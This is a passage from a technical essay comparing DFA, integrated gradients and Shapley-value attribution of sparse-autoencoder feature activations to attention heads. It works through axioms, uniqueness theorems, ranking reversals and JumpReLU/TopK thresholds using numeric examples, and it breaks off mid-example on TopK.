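IG and the Shapley value pass, but DFA fails, as we can see by adding a second feature with the opposite encoder. For this feature, the heads contribute −3, −2 and −1 and the bias is 4, so its score is −2 and it is off. The first feature's activation minus the second's always equals the first feature's score. But subtracting the second feature's DFA credits from the first's gives 6, 4 and 2, while applying DFA to the score itself gives 3, 2 and 1. Giving zero credit at inactive features would repair this, and would turn DFA into IG with the bias as a contributor.

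Affine scale invariance means that credits don't depend on the units or the zero point we use to record a contribution. If T replaces one contribution c_i by k·c_i + d, then

φ(c, c′, F) = φ(T(c), T(c′), F∘T⁻¹)

where F∘T⁻¹ undoes the change before computing the activation. Suppose we record A's contribution relative to its average of 2. The 3 becomes 1, the baseline of 0 becomes −2, and the formula for the activation adds the 2 back. IG and the Shapley value give the same credits as before, because A still changes by 3 from its baseline. DFA takes the recorded contribution as the credit, so A's credit falls to 1 unless we remember to subtract the new baseline.

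IG with the bias as a contributor passes only if we keep the added 2 separate from the bias. If we merge them, the bias becomes −2, and the heads' credits change from 3, 2 and 1 to 3/2, 1 and 1/2. This could happen in practice with encoders that subtract a centring vector, since it isn't obvious whether to count that constant as part of the bias.

Proportionality applies when the activation depends only on the sum of the contributions. If F(c) = g(c₁ + ... + cₙ) and the baseline is zero, then

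φ_h = k × c_h

with the same k for every head. The Shapley value fails, since A and B contribute 3 and 2 but get equal credit. The other methods pass.

Demand monotonicity requires that if F never falls as c_h rises, then raising c_h alone does not lower φ_h. The name comes from cost sharing, where c_h is the quantity a customer demands.

Continuity requires nearly identical inputs to have nearly identical credits, provided that F is continuous. DFA and the Shapley value pass. IG with the bias as a contributor fails, because every head's credit jumps from zero to its full contribution when the feature turns on. IG with a fixed bias passes unless the bias is exactly zero, which makes the two versions of IG identical. Even when it passes, its credits can change very quickly. Suppose the bias is −0.01 and A contributes 5. As B's contribution rises from −4.99 to −4.9, A's credit rises from 0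 to 4.5, although the activation rises only from 0 to 0.09.

The table gives the results for one ReLU feature with a zero baseline. The Shapley value treats the bias as fixed.

| Axiom | DFA | IG, bias fixed | IG, bias as contributor | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | no | yes | only with the bias's credit | yes |
| Dummy | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Symmetry | yes | yes | yes | yes |
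| Linearity | no | yes | yes | yes |
| Affine scale invariance | only if we subtract the baseline | yes | only if added constants stay separate from the bias | yes |
| Proportionality | yes | yes | yes | no |
| Demand monotonicity | yes | no | no | yes |
| Continuity | yes | yes, unless the bias is zero | no | yes |

### Proportionality against monotonicity

Suppose a method is proportional, so that φ_h = k × c_h. If S is the sum of the contributions, the credits add up to kS. Completeness requires this total to equal g(S) − g(0), which determines k:

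φ_h = c_h × (g(S) − g(0)) / S

This formula holds whenever S isn't zero, and it is the same as the one for IG with a fixed bias. The derivation uses no gradients or paths, so every complete and proportional method must give these credits for a thresholded sum.

The formula breaks monotonicity when a head's contribution is negative. Let the bias be −1, and let heads A and B contribute 12 and −10. The sum is 2 and the activation is 1, so k is 1/2 and B's credit is −5. If B's contribution rises to −9, the sum is 3 and the activation is 2, so k is 2/3 and B's credit is −6. B's credit falls even though its contribution and the activation both rise.

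This happens because k is the fraction of the straight path along which the feature is active. Weakening B by a tenth raises that fraction by a third, which more than makes up for B's smaller contribution. If we keep weakening B, its credit reaches a minimum of about −6.07 when B contributes about −8.5, then rises to zero. If we instead strengthen B, its credit reaches zero when B contributes −11, which is just enough to keep the feature off. A researcher comparing prompts would therefore blame B most when it moderately suppresses the feature, and not at all when it suppresses the feature completely.

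The Shapley value gives B −5 in the first case and −4.5 in the second. It always satisfies demand monotonicity for a thresholded sum, because each of its terms compares the activation with and without the head, and raising the head's contribution never lowers the activation when the head is included. But its credits aren't always proportional to the heads' contributions. After B weakens, A gets a credit of 6.5 for a contribution of 12, or 0.54 per unit, while B gets 0.5 per unit. In the first case, the Shapley value happens to give the same credits as IG.

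DFA gives B a credit of −10 and then −9. It is proportional and monotone, but its credits sum to 2 and then 3, while the activation is 1 and then 2.

These axioms don't conflict if every contribution is positive. Proportional credit is then the rise in the activation multiplied by the head's share of the sum, c_h / S. Raising c_h can't lower either factor, so it can't lower the credit. Sun and Sundararajan also observe that scale-invariant path methods are monotone for convex functions, whose slope never falls, such as the ReLU. They don't restrict this claim to positive contributions, but the example with B shows that the restriction is necessary.

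In economics, the conflict arises even without negative quantities, because different goods can affect the total cost in different ways. In *Three Methods to Share Joint Costs or Surplus*, Friedman and Moulin (1995) find that no cost-sharing method that satisfies dummy and additivity (linearity for plain sums) can satisfy both demand monotonicity and proportionality (which they call "average cost pricing").

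### How two methods can each be unique

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one method satisfies a given list of axioms. Researchers have proved such theorems for both IG and the Shapley value. The theorems don't contradict each other, because they use different axioms or cover different functions.

Sun and Sundararajan consider sums of products in which no variable appears more than once per product, plus any functions of single variables. They prove that, within this narrow class, only one method satisfies completeness, dummy, additivity, symmetry, affine scale invariance and a condition on the sign of the credit. Under the last condition, if F never falls as a variable rises, the variable doesn't get negative credit above its baseline or positive credit below it. Both IG and the Shapley value reduce to this method within the class. For example, both give each factor in the product 3 ×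 2 a credit of 3. Sun and Sundararajan also prove that IG and the Shapley value coincide only for functions in this class. The ReLU of a sum isn't in it, so the uniqueness theorem doesn't determine which method to use for a feature.

An example from Sundararajan and Najmi shows how the methods separate. The cube of x₁ + x₂ is 216 when x₁ is 5 and x₂ is 1. IG gives x₁ 180 and x₂ 36, while the Shapley value gives them 170 and 46. Expanding the cube shows where the difference comes from:

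(x₁ + x₂)³ = x₁³ + 3x₁²x₂ + 3x₁x₂² + x₂³ = 125 + 75 + 15 + 1

The Shapley value divides each mixed term equally among its variables. IG divides it in proportion to their exponents, so x₁ gets two thirds of the 75 and one third of the 15. If no variable appears more than once in a product, every exponent is 1 and the two rules agree, as they do for Sun and Sundararajan's class of functions.

Lundstrom and Razaviyayn prove that IG is the only method that follows the exponent rule and whose credits for a smooth function are the limit of its credits for the function's polynomial approximations. For x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ with both variables equal to 2, IG gives x₁ 100/101 of the total, which they find fairer than the half given by the Shapley value. No single polynomial series describes a ReLU, because it has a kink. However, they show that IG on smooth approximations to a ReLU network approaches IG on the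 network itself, as long as the path doesn't run along a kink.

Sundararajan and Najmi aim for a theorem that covers nearly all functions, so they borrow results about cost sharing. Costs never fall as demand rises, and demands are never negative, so they first convert the attribution problem:

1. Shift and flip each variable so that its baseline is zero and its actual value isn't negative. Affine scale invariance ensures that the credits stay the same.
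2. Add a linear function steep enough to make the result never fall in any variable.
3. Calculate the credits for this new function and subtract those for the added linear function. Linearity ensures that the difference is the credit for the original function.

Theorems by Friedman and Moulin imply that the Shapley value is the only complete method that satisfies linearity, dummy, affine scale invariance, symmetry and demand monotonicity. They also imply that IG is the only such method if we replace demand monotonicity with proportionality.

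The proofs borrowed from the cost-sharing literature have gaps. In *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method and Extensions*, Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn (2022) point out that neural networks belong to a different class of functions from those in that literature, which undermines earlier claims that IG is unique. They repair the argument by adding an axiom, non-decreasing positivity, which requires that no input gets negative credit if F never falls as any input moves from its baseline towards its actual value. In the running example, this axiom rules out splitting the loss from the bias equally, which gave C a credit of −1/3.

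Together with this axiom, completeness, linearity and dummy imply that a method is an average of path methods with monotone paths. IG and the Shapley value both have this form. IG uses one straight path, while the Shapley value averages over paths that add the heads one at a time.

Symmetry alone doesn't guarantee a straight path. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn describe a counterexample in which the path is straight when two inputs have equal values and equal baselines, but bends otherwise. In the running example, all three contributions differ, so symmetry places no restriction on the path. Affine scale invariance rules out such paths by requiring the path to have the same shape for all inputs. Together, the two axioms make IG unique among methods that use a single path, but the restriction to a single path already excludes the Shapley value.

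Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also prove a broader result, without assuming a path, that IG is the only method that satisfies completeness, linearity, affine scale invariance, non-decreasing positivity and proportionality. The theorem covers ReLU networks wherever IG is defined, so it applies to a ReLU feature.

Another characterisation of IG uses "monotonicity" in a different sense from demand monotonicity, which compares two inputs to the same function. Young (1985), in *Producer Incentives in Cost Allocation*, instead compares two functions at the same input, and requires a method to charge a lower unit cost for a product if its marginal cost falls everywhere. He proves that the Aumann-Shapley method, the ancestor of IG, is the only symmetric method with this property.

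Lundstrom and Razaviyayn extend the condition to compare different inputs. If F is at least as sensitive to one input as to another at every point, the first must get at least as much credit per unit. The ReLU of a sum is equally sensitive to all heads, so they must all get the same credit per unit, which again makes credit proportional to input. The Shapley value fails this condition because it gives 0.28 per unit to A, 0.42 to B and 0.33 to C.

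Ancona and colleagues make a stronger claim for the Shapley value, that it is the only method satisfying completeness, dummy, symmetry, linearity and continuity. This is true if each head must be either fully present or fully absent, in which case continuity isn't needed, but it is false if heads can also be partly present. Sundararajan and Najmi describe a method that splits each head into m equal parts, calculates the Shapley value of every part, and adds up the values for each head. This method satisfies all five axioms but differs from the Shapley value. With two parts per head, the credits in the example are 0.97, 0.67 and 0.37, and as m increases, the credits approach those of IG.

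### Why local credits can't account for the bias

DFA and IG have counterparts in the economics of pricing. In *The Determination of Marginal Cost Prices under a Set of Axioms*, Samet and Tauman (1982) characterise a family of pricing rules that includes marginal cost prices and Aumann-Shapley prices. Marginal cost prices correspond to DFA on an active feature, since each head gets its contribution times the slope at the actual input. If the prices must also cover the total cost, the only rule left in the family is Aumann-Shapley prices, which correspond to IG. We might hope to find a rule that covers the total using only local information.

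Srinivas and Fleuret (2019), in *Full-Gradient Representation for Neural Network Visualization*, prove that methods that give one number per input variable, such as the slope, cannot in general satisfy both locality and completeness for piecewise-linear functions, which include ReLU networks. Their locality axiom, weak dependence, requires these numbers to depend only on the weights and bias of the linear piece that contains the input, so they must be the same everywhere on that piece. Their completeness axiom is weaker than the usual one, requiring only that some formula can recover the function's value from these numbers and the input. If the method uses a baseline, the formula may also use the baseline and its numbers, and it must recover the change in the function's value.

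The proof is by counting. With n inputs, a linear piece has n slopes and one constant, but the method gives only n numbers. Two functions with different constants can therefore get the same numbers, and no formula can recover both functions' values from those numbers.

For example, suppose heads A, B and C contribute 3, 2 and 1 to each of two features, one with a bias of −4 and the other with a bias of −3. The features' activations are 2 and 3, but both have a slope of 1 for every head, so DFA gives 3, 2 and 1 in both cases. Because the contributions and slopes are the same for both features, no other local formula could account for the missing bias either.

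IG does distinguish the two features, giving a credit per unit of 1/3 for the first and 1/2 for the second. However, credit per unit also changes within a single linear piece. If all three heads double their contributions, it rises from 1/3 to 2/3 at the first feature, although the slope is still 1. The Shapley value also depends on what happens outside the active piece.

Srinivas and Fleuret give an example in which this dependence reverses the ranking of two inputs. Their function is x₁ + 3x₂ when both inputs are at most 1, and 3x₁ + x₂ when both are greater than 1. With a zero baseline, IG assigns x₁ and x₂ credits of 2.5 and 3.5 at (1.5, 1.5), 4 and 4 at (2, 2), and 10 and 6 at (4, 4). The function is three times as sensitive to x₁ as to x₂ at all three points.

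Their function jumps to zero in the remaining cases, so no ordinary ReLU network computes it. But the reversal doesn't depend on the jumps. The network

x₁ + 3x₂ + 2ReLU(x₁ − 1) − 2ReLU(x₂ − 1)

gives exactly the same credits at these points. A single thresholded sum can't produce such a reversal, since IG multiplies every head's contribution by the same factor, but an output that adds up several features can.

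Despite the impossibility result, local credits can be complete if the network has no biases, or if the baseline and the input lie on the same linear piece. With a bias of +1 in the example, the feature would be active even with all the heads at zero. DFA, IG with a fixed bias and the Shapley value would then all give credits of 3, 2 and 1, which add up to 6, the rise in the activation from 1 to 7.

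To avoid the conflict in other cases, Srinivas and Fleuret give each bias its own credit. For a ReLU network f with inputs x and biases b, they prove that

f(x; b) = ∇ₓf · x + ∇_b f · b

where ∇ₓf and ∇_b f are the slopes with respect to the inputs and the biases. In the running example, this gives 3 + 2 + 1 − 4 = 2, as does IG with the bias as a contributor. The result is complete and uses only local information, but it needs n + 1 numbers instead of n. If we then divide the −4 among the heads, we are back to n numbers, and the impossibility result applies again.

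Srinivas and Fleuret face the same limit when they apply their method to images. They merge the bias credits with the input credits to draw a single map of the important pixels, and they acknowledge that this map can't satisfy both axioms.

### Should axioms settle the choice?

Ancona and colleagues favour choosing a method by its axioms, partly because there is no ground truth for how much credit an input deserves, and explanations that look convincing can be misleading. Sarpong and Commey add that whether a method satisfies an axiom is a matter of proof, so the answer doesn't depend on the model or dataset. In their view, asking which of two methods is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms we prefer. Stating the axioms makes that choice explicit, though experiments can't settle it.

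One objection is that a uniqueness theorem applies only after we have decided what to divide and what it means for a player to be absent. Sundararajan and Najmi say that the many ways of setting up the Shapley value make its uniqueness "meaningless" for explaining models. In the example, the Shapley value gives A 5/6 if the bias is fixed, but 25/12 if the bias is a fourth player. Both results satisfy the Shapley axioms, which don't determine which game to use.

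The guarantees can also fail when we calculate credit one layer at a time. In the earlier example with heads D, E and F, working backwards gave F half the credit, although all three heads were equally necessary. Sundararajan and Najmi point out that the result depends on how the network arranges the calculation. If it multiplies three inputs two at a time, the input multiplied last gets more credit than the others, even though the order doesn't change the function.

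Some axioms are also less compelling for attention heads than for the problems that inspired them. Heads' contributions to a score all have the same units, so Sun and Sundararajan's defense of scale invariance, that variables may measure entirely different things, doesn't apply. If we drop scale invariance, we can consider the third method in Friedman and Moulin's title, serial cost sharing, which satisfies demand monotonicity. It raises all the contributions from zero at the same speed, stopping each at its actual value. In the example, C stops at 1, the feature turns on when A and B reach 1.5, and the final credits for A, B and C are 1.5, 0.5 and 0. These sum to 2, but C gets nothing even though removing it would halve the activation.

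Lundstrom and Razaviyayn doubt that there is a single best attribution method and suggest using the axioms to identify where each method is suitable. They find proportionality reasonable when investors all put in money and the return depends only on the total, but less obviously reasonable for the inputs to a neural network. Sun and Sundararajan report a related criticism from Friedman and Moulin, who consider the axiom not very natural because it applies only in some cases.

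A feature that reads a single attention layer is one of those cases. It adds up the contributions before applying the threshold, so a unit from one head has the same effect as a unit from another. Proportionality is therefore more persuasive for features than for neural networks in general. If all the contributions are positive, we can choose it without giving up monotonicity. Its main drawback is the tie between A and B, which matters to someone who cares more about which heads are necessary than about how much each supplied.

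The argument is weaker when some heads suppress the feature, because proportional credit can then assign a head more blame as its suppression weakens. It is also weaker across several layers, where an early head's contribution may pass through other thresholds first. The final activation then doesn't depend only on a sum, so proportionality doesn't apply directly. The uniqueness theorem for IG still covers these cases, but only by extending proportionality through linearity and the other axioms. Someone who accepts proportionality for a single feature could reasonably reject that extension.

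## How far do the methods disagree about which heads matter?

For one feature on one prompt, DFA, integrated gradients (IG) and the Shapley value never rank two heads in opposite orders. One method may tie two heads that another separates, as the Shapley value does with A and B, and the gaps between heads' credits differ from method to method. Reversals appear when we add up credits over several prompts or features. The Shapley value also changes when we regroup the contributors, for example by counting two heads as one.

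### Why two heads never change places on one feature

Suppose head i contributes at least as much as head j, so that c_i ≥ c_j. Let g(S) be the activation when the contributions sum to S, and assume only that g never falls as S rises. The baseline is zero.

DFA credits each head with its contribution, so if head i contributes at least as much as head j, it gets at least as much credit. IG multiplies every contribution by the same factor, which is (g(S) − g(0)) / S, or the slope of g at zero if S is zero. If g never decreases, this factor can't be negative, so IG also gives i at least as much credit as j.

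For the Shapley value, pair each order of joining with the order in which i and j have swapped places. Let T be the set of other heads already present when i joins in the first order. If i comes before j, then i joins T in the first order and j joins T in the second. If i comes after j, then i joins T and j in the first order, while j joins T and i in the second, and both end with the same set of heads. Either way, i's effect in the first order exceeds j's effect in the second by g(c_T + c_i) − g(c_T + c_j), where c_T is the sum of the contributions in T. Averaging over all orders gives

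φ_i − φ_j = Σ_T u(T) × (g(c_T + c_i) − g(c_T + c_j))

u(T) = |T|! (n − |T| − 2)! / (n − 1)!

where the sum covers every set T without i and j. Swapping the smaller contribution for the larger one never lowers the activation, so no term is negative and φ_i ≥ φ_j.

*A Ratio-Based Shapley Value for Collaborative Machine Learning* (2025) uses the same pairing to show that i gets strictly more if the swap raises the worth of at least one coalition. In the running example, replacing B with A changes nothing, whether or not C is present, so A and B tie. Replacing C with A changes the activation only when B is present, raising it from 0 to 1. The weight u(T) for that case is 1/2, which equals the gap between A's 5/6 and C's 1/3.

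Game theorists call this relation desirability. *Desirability and social rankings* (2024) defines player i as at least as desirable as j if replacing j with i never lowers a coalition's worth. In most games, the relation leaves some pairs of players unranked, because i helps more in one coalition and j in another. For a thresholded sum, it ranks all players by their contributions.

The result depends on three assumptions. All three methods must use the same baseline, since measuring DFA from zero and IG from another prompt can reverse the order of two heads for reasons unrelated to the threshold. The activation must depend only on the sum of the heads' contributions, which fails under TopK because the heads also feed the competing features. And g must never decrease. GELU violates this slightly, because it dips below zero for negative scores. If two heads contribute −1 and −2 to a GELU with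 no bias, their Shapley values are about −0.06 and 0.05, so the head that lowered the score more gets more credit. IG still ranks the −1 head higher.

The proof also applies only to signed credits, but researchers often rank heads by absolute size. Suppose three heads contribute 4, 2 and −2.5 to a ReLU feature with no bias. DFA and IG both give 4, 2 and −2.5, so the suppressing head ranks second by size. The Shapley values are about 3.42, 1.67 and −1.58, so the signed order is the same but the suppressing head ranks third by size.

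### Totals over prompts and features

We usually care about more than one prompt. Suppose the running example has a second prompt, on which A contributes 4, B contributes 4.5 and C contributes nothing. The bias is still −4, so the activation is 4.5.

| Method | First prompt (A, B) | Second prompt (A, B) | Total (A, B) |
|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 3, 2 | 4, 4.5 | 7, 6.5 |
| IG, bias fixed | 1, 0.67 | 2.12, 2.38 | 3.12, 3.05 |
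| Shapley value | 0.83, 0.83 | 2, 2.5 | 2.83, 3.33 |

Overall, A leads under DFA and IG, but B leads under the Shapley value. No two methods rank the heads in opposite orders on the same prompt, but they weight each prompt's gap differently. DFA counts both A's lead of 1 on the first prompt and B's lead of 0.5 on the second in full. The Shapley value gives the heads equal credit on the first prompt, because neither can activate the feature alone, but keeps all of B's lead on the second, because B can activate the feature alone and A can't.

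IG falls in between. Its factor is 1/3 on the first prompt and about 0.53 on the second, so it gives relatively more weight to the prompt where B leads, and A stays ahead only narrowly. If B contributed 4.7 instead of 4.5 on the second prompt, IG would favour B by 3.21 to 3.16, while DFA would still favour A by 7 to 6.7.

If one head contributes at least as much as another on every prompt, its total is at least as large in all of these methods. The methods can therefore reverse the order of two heads only if each contributes more than the other on some prompts. This is unlikely at the top of the ranking for the "board" feature, which has one dominant head, but could easily happen for the "Which" feature, which has several substantial heads. Comparing the heads' contributions prompt by prompt, which requires only DFA, shows whether the choice of method could matter.

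The same numbers could describe two features on a single prompt, with a later part of the model adding their activations. IG would then give A the most credit for the sum, while the Shapley value would give B the most, even though the two methods rank the heads in the same order for each feature.

If the later part of the network subtracts one feature from another, even a head that ranks first everywhere can lose that rank. This happens in the earlier network that computes the smaller of two inputs, where IG attributes the whole output to the smaller input. For inputs of 5 and 1 and a baseline of zero, Sundararajan and Najmi report Shapley values of 2.5 and −1.5, but their own definition gives 1/2 each, because neither input raises the minimum without the other.

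### Merging and splitting contributors

Suppose we count B and C in the running example as one unit that contributes 3. A and the unit each need the other to activate the feature, so the Shapley value gives each of them 1. When B and C are counted separately, they get 5/6 and 1/3, for a total of 7/6. Merging them therefore moves 1/6 from the pair to A, although the model hasn't changed. DFA gives the pair 3 and IG gives it 1 whether or not they are merged, because each method multiplies a contribution by a factor that depends only on the total.

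The Banzhaf index gives a different result again. It assigns the pair a credit of 1 both before and after the merger, but A's credit rises from 3/4 to 1.

Splitting one contributor into several can change its total share of the credit, which is a practical concern for people who pay for training data. *Quotient Semivalues for False-Name-Resistant Data Attribution* (2026) describes two providers, A and B, whose data are valuable only together. If A registers under two names and splits its data so that all three parts are necessary, each name gets 1/3, and A's share rises from 1/2 to 2/3. A researcher who decides what counts as a contributor when attributing to attention heads can have the same effect by accident.

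Splitting a head doesn't always increase its total credit. Suppose A contributes 6 and B contributes 2 to a feature with a bias of −1. A's Shapley value is 5.5, but if we split A into two halves of 3, the halves together get only 5.33. The threshold is low enough that either half of A exceeds it alone, so after the split B more often joins a feature that is already on.

Lee, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Faithful Group Shapley Value*, give a condition under which splitting a group of data points raises its expected total. If U(s) is the expected worth of s points, they require

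U(s + 3) − 3U(s + 2) + 3U(s + 1) − U(s) > 0

A ReLU that counts equal units satisfies this condition just before its threshold and violates it just after, so the condition doesn't determine the direction for features. The direction depends on where the threshold lies relative to the contributions.

As a remedy, Lee and colleagues calculate each data point's Shapley value and credit a group with the sum of its members' values. They prove that this is the only rule that satisfies their versions of the usual Shapley axioms and keeps a group's credit the same however we group the rest of the data. This works well when there is an obvious smallest unit, but a head's contribution has none, since we can divide it by source token, then divide each token's part by the earlier layers that produced it. Dividing ever more finely leads to IG, as we showed earlier by splitting heads into m equal parts.

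IG descends from the Aumann-Shapley method in economics. Sprumont (2004), in *Aumann-Shapley Pricing*, shows that for goods in indivisible units, three properties characterise this method: additivity, dummy and a rule that customers never gain by merging or splitting their orders. DFA also satisfies the merging rule, but the result doesn't apply to it because its credits need not add up to the total.

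Bahel and Trudeau (2013), in *Consistency requirements and pattern methods in cost sharing problems with technological cooperation*, study a wider setting where the cost also depends on who takes part. In this setting, infinitely many methods are immune to merging and splitting. Their version of the rule applies to orders that affect the cost only through their sum, as heads do for a single feature. When contributions pass through different intermediate features, two heads may no longer be interchangeable unit for unit, so it is less clear that a merged pair should keep its credit.

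### Crediting heads or source positions

When we trace a head's credit back to the tokens it attended to, we have to decide what counts as a contributor. In the earlier DFA example, head A's contribution of 3 consisted of 2.5 from token x and 0.5 from token y. Suppose B and C each attend to one token. We can treat each head as a player, or each pair of a head and a source token.

| Players | A | B | C |
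|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.33 |
| Heads and source tokens | 0.92 (x 0.75, y 0.17) | 0.75 | 0.33 |

Dividing A by source token breaks its tie with B. A gains Shapley credit only because we counted it as two players, so a head's credit can depend on how widely it spreads its attention. Under IG, x gets 5/6 and y gets 1/6, which add up to A's usual credit of 1. We calculated these figures with the attention weights fixed, as in DFA.

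A researcher who wants to compare heads can avoid this by computing each head's credit first and then dividing it among source positions. *Every Component Is a Lookup* (Chen, Plaat and van Stein, 2026) uses a linear rule for the second step, giving each source position a share of the head's credit in proportion to how much it added to the head's output in the relevant direction. Applied to A's Shapley value of 0.83, this rule would give x 0.69 and y 0.14, and the credits of B and C would not change. When positive and negative contributions nearly cancel, dividing by their sum would produce enormous shares, so Chen and colleagues keep the denominator from becoming too small. The shares then no longer add up exactly to the head's credit.

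Saurez and colleagues take a similar two-step approach, using the Shapley values of a head's queries, keys and values as weights to credit the earlier components that supplied each of them. The Shapley calculation within a head can't take credit from other heads. Chen and colleagues also trace credit through queries, keys and values, but they give each a weight of one third instead of calculating the weights.

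### Comparisons on real models

Kobayashi and colleagues, whose method divides MLP activations among source tokens, compared IG with the Shapley value on BERT-tiny, their smallest model. They calculated Shapley values by exact enumeration, random sampling and the regression method KernelSHAP, and timed all four methods on inputs of 5, 10 and 15 tokens. IG took less than a second on each input, while all three Shapley methods took more than 15 minutes on the longest.

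The difference in speed is partly due to the software. Each neuron at each token has its own game, so there are many games, but each depends only on a sum. The general-purpose Shapley library they used doesn't take advantage of this, but the table of sums described earlier would. The result is a good reason to avoid that library for this task, but it is weak evidence of how long Shapley values take to compute for one feature with a dozen heads.

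Kobayashi and colleagues compared the credits on 10 inputs of at most 15 tokens from a set of film reviews. They found similar results across methods and conclude that their findings don't depend much on which one they use. That is reasonable for what they measured, which was how much each component changes the ranking of token influences. But two methods can give the same amount of change and still produce different rankings. If the ranking before the MLP is X, Y, Z, one method might swap X and Y and the other Y and Z. Both would score 0.5 but rank different tokens as most influential.

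Ten short inputs to one small model are also too few to show how often such disagreements occur. The experiment used tokens rather than heads as the players, and GELU has no sharp threshold. It is a useful check on one paper's conclusions, but only weak evidence that IG and the Shapley value would choose the same heads for a sparse feature.

*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) makes a larger comparison that covers heads but not Shapley values. It ranks whole attention heads and MLP blocks by their importance to a model's answers, on a benchmark with 12 combinations of task and model. Its method learns the ranking through training. At each step, it picks a random number of components to keep, mostly replaces the others with their values on a contrasting prompt, and adjusts the ranking to preserve the original answer. Rankings from the weaker gradient-based methods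 clearly differed from the learned ranking for MLP blocks, but not for attention heads. Replacing one component at a time gave a ranking close to the learned one.

This is consistent with RelP's gains being smaller for attention outputs than for MLP outputs. It suggests that the ranking of heads is fairly robust to the choice of method when the target is the model's answer. A sparse feature is a harder case because its threshold lies between the heads and the activation we want to divide among them.

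## What changes when the threshold is a jump, or a competition among features?

Most of the credits computed so far are for a ReLU feature, whose activation grows gradually from zero once the score passes the threshold. JumpReLU and TopK features jump from zero to full strength. For JumpReLU, DFA's credits can therefore add up to the activation, while integrated gradients (IG), as software usually computes it, misses most of the total. TopK complicates attribution further because a head can raise a feature's score while raising competing features' scores even more.

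### A jump of four units

In the JumpReLU version of the running example, the heads contribute 3, 2 and 1, there is no bias, and the threshold is 4. The score and the activation are both 6, so DFA's credits of 3, 2 and 1 sum to the activation. They no longer do when the feature is off. If B contributed nothing, the score would be 4, which does not exceed the threshold, so the activation would be 0, but DFA would still distribute 4 units of credit.

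For IG, we again raise all three heads together from zero. The activation stays at zero until the heads reach two thirds of their strength, jumps to 4, and then climbs to 6. Its slope is 0 before the jump and 1 after it, so the average slope is 1/3 and the credits are 1, 2/3 and 1/3, exactly as for the ReLU. The credits sum to 2. They leave out the other 4 units of activation, which come from the jump, where there is no derivative to average. Sundararajan and colleagues state in a footnote that their completeness proof requires the function to be continuous everywhere, so the proof does not cover this case.

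Sharing the missing 4 units in proportion to the contributions adds 2, 4/3 and 2/3, which brings the credits back to 3, 2 and 1. The earlier formula for complete and proportional credit, c_h × (g(S) − g(0)) / S, doesn't require g to be continuous, so it still applies here and gives the same credits.

The Shapley value needs no derivatives, so the jump causes it no difficulty. We can see what the jump does by writing the activation as two parts:

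JumpReLU(S) = ReLU(S − 4) + 4 × (1 if S > 4, and 0 otherwise)

The first part is the ReLU feature from before, with Shapley values of 5/6, 5/6 and 1/3. The second part is 4 when the feature fires and 0 otherwise. A and B share the credit for firing equally and C gets none, so this part adds 2 to the Shapley values of A and B.

| Method | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DFA | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
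| IG from ordinary derivatives | 1 | 2/3 | 1/3 | 2 |
| IG with the jump shared in proportion | 3 | 2 | 1 | 6 |
| Shapley value | 17/6 | 17/6 | 1/3 | 6 |

The vote now makes up two thirds of the activation, so the Shapley value is also sensitive to the threshold. If the threshold were 3.9 instead of 4, A and C could activate the feature without B. The credits for A, B and C would then change from 2.83, 2.83 and 0.33 to 3.5, 1.5 and 1, even though their contributions and the activation would stay the same. The same shift in a ReLU's bias moved the credits by less than a tenth of a unit.

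Proportional credit still has a problem with heads that suppress a feature, but in a different form. Suppose A contributes 12 and B contributes −9. The sum is 3 and the feature is off, so the activation hasn't changed from its baseline and both heads get zero credit. If B weakens to −7, the sum is 5, the feature turns on, and B's credit drops to −7. With a ReLU, B's credit fell gradually as its suppression weakened. With a JumpReLU and no bias, it falls only when the feature turns on, then rises as B weakens further.

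### Other ways to share the jump

Lenders met the same problem with credit-scoring models that include decision trees, whose output is flat except where it jumps. In *Generalized Integrated Gradients*, Merrill, Ward and colleagues (2019) replace each jump with a ramp, apply IG, and take the limit as the ramp gets steeper. They warn that when several variables are involved, different ramps can approach the same jump and yield different attributions. They choose ramps that are level in every direction parallel to the boundary.

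For a feature, this means using a ramp that depends only on the total score, so IG divides the jump in the ratio 3:2:1, as it does any other increase.

Merrill and colleagues also describe the rule as assigning credit along the normal, the direction perpendicular to the boundary. Taken literally, this would divide a feature's jump equally among the three heads, because their contributions count equally towards the sum. Adding 4/3 to each head's IG credit would give 7/3, 2 and 5/3, so C would get more credit than it contributed. The division would also change if we measured A's contribution in different units.

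Their uniqueness proof covers only boundaries where a single variable passes a fixed value, such as a decision tree's split on whether income exceeds some amount, so it doesn't apply to a threshold on a sum of heads. The better argument for 3, 2 and 1 is from proportionality, but someone who prefers the Shapley value has already rejected that argument.

### What software returns

Neural network libraries compute gradients automatically, using a rule for each operation. In Rajamanoharan and colleagues' pseudocode for JumpReLU, the rule multiplies the gradient passed back to the score by 1 above the threshold and by 0 below it. The threshold itself gets an artificial gradient inside a narrow window around the jump, because otherwise training couldn't adjust it. According to a comment in the code, the score gets no such artificial gradient. Running IG through this function therefore gives 1,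 2/3 and 1/3.

The usual safeguard doesn't help. Sundararajan and colleagues advise checking that the credits add up to the change in the output, and taking more steps along the path if they don't. They find that 20 to 300 steps typically bring the sum within 5% of that change. In the example, the credits sum to 2.1 with 20 steps and to 2 with 300, so extra steps only bring the sum closer to the wrong total.

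Finding where the score crosses the threshold and adding the jump there is more reliable than extending the artificial gradient to the score. In principle the gradient recovers the jump, because it adds up to exactly 4 units across the window. But Rajamanoharan and colleagues use a window only 0.001 wide, and the score in the example goes from 0 to 6. With 300 evenly spaced steps, about 19 runs in 20 would miss the window, and the other would add 80 units instead of 4. For a single feature, neither method is needed, since the formula gives the answer directly.

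DFA and the attribution graphs of Ameisen and colleagues avoid this problem because they divide up scores rather than activations, which doesn't require a derivative at the jump. The risk is greatest when someone applies IG to a model's output through many JumpReLU features. IG then omits the jump of every feature that is off at the baseline and on at the actual input, and the omission is largest for features with high thresholds.

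### When a head also helps the rivals

Under TopK, the scores of the other features set a feature's threshold. If the heads changed only that feature's score, the threshold would be fixed and TopK would behave like JumpReLU. In practice, every head writes a vector that changes the scores of many features at once.

Suppose only the highest-scoring feature is kept (k = 1). Head A adds 3 to feature F and 4 to a competing feature G, while head B adds 2 to F and nothing to G.

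| Heads present | Score of F | Score of G | Activation of F |
|---|---|---|---|
| none | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A | 3 | 4 | 0 |
| B | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| A and B | 5 | 4 | 5 |

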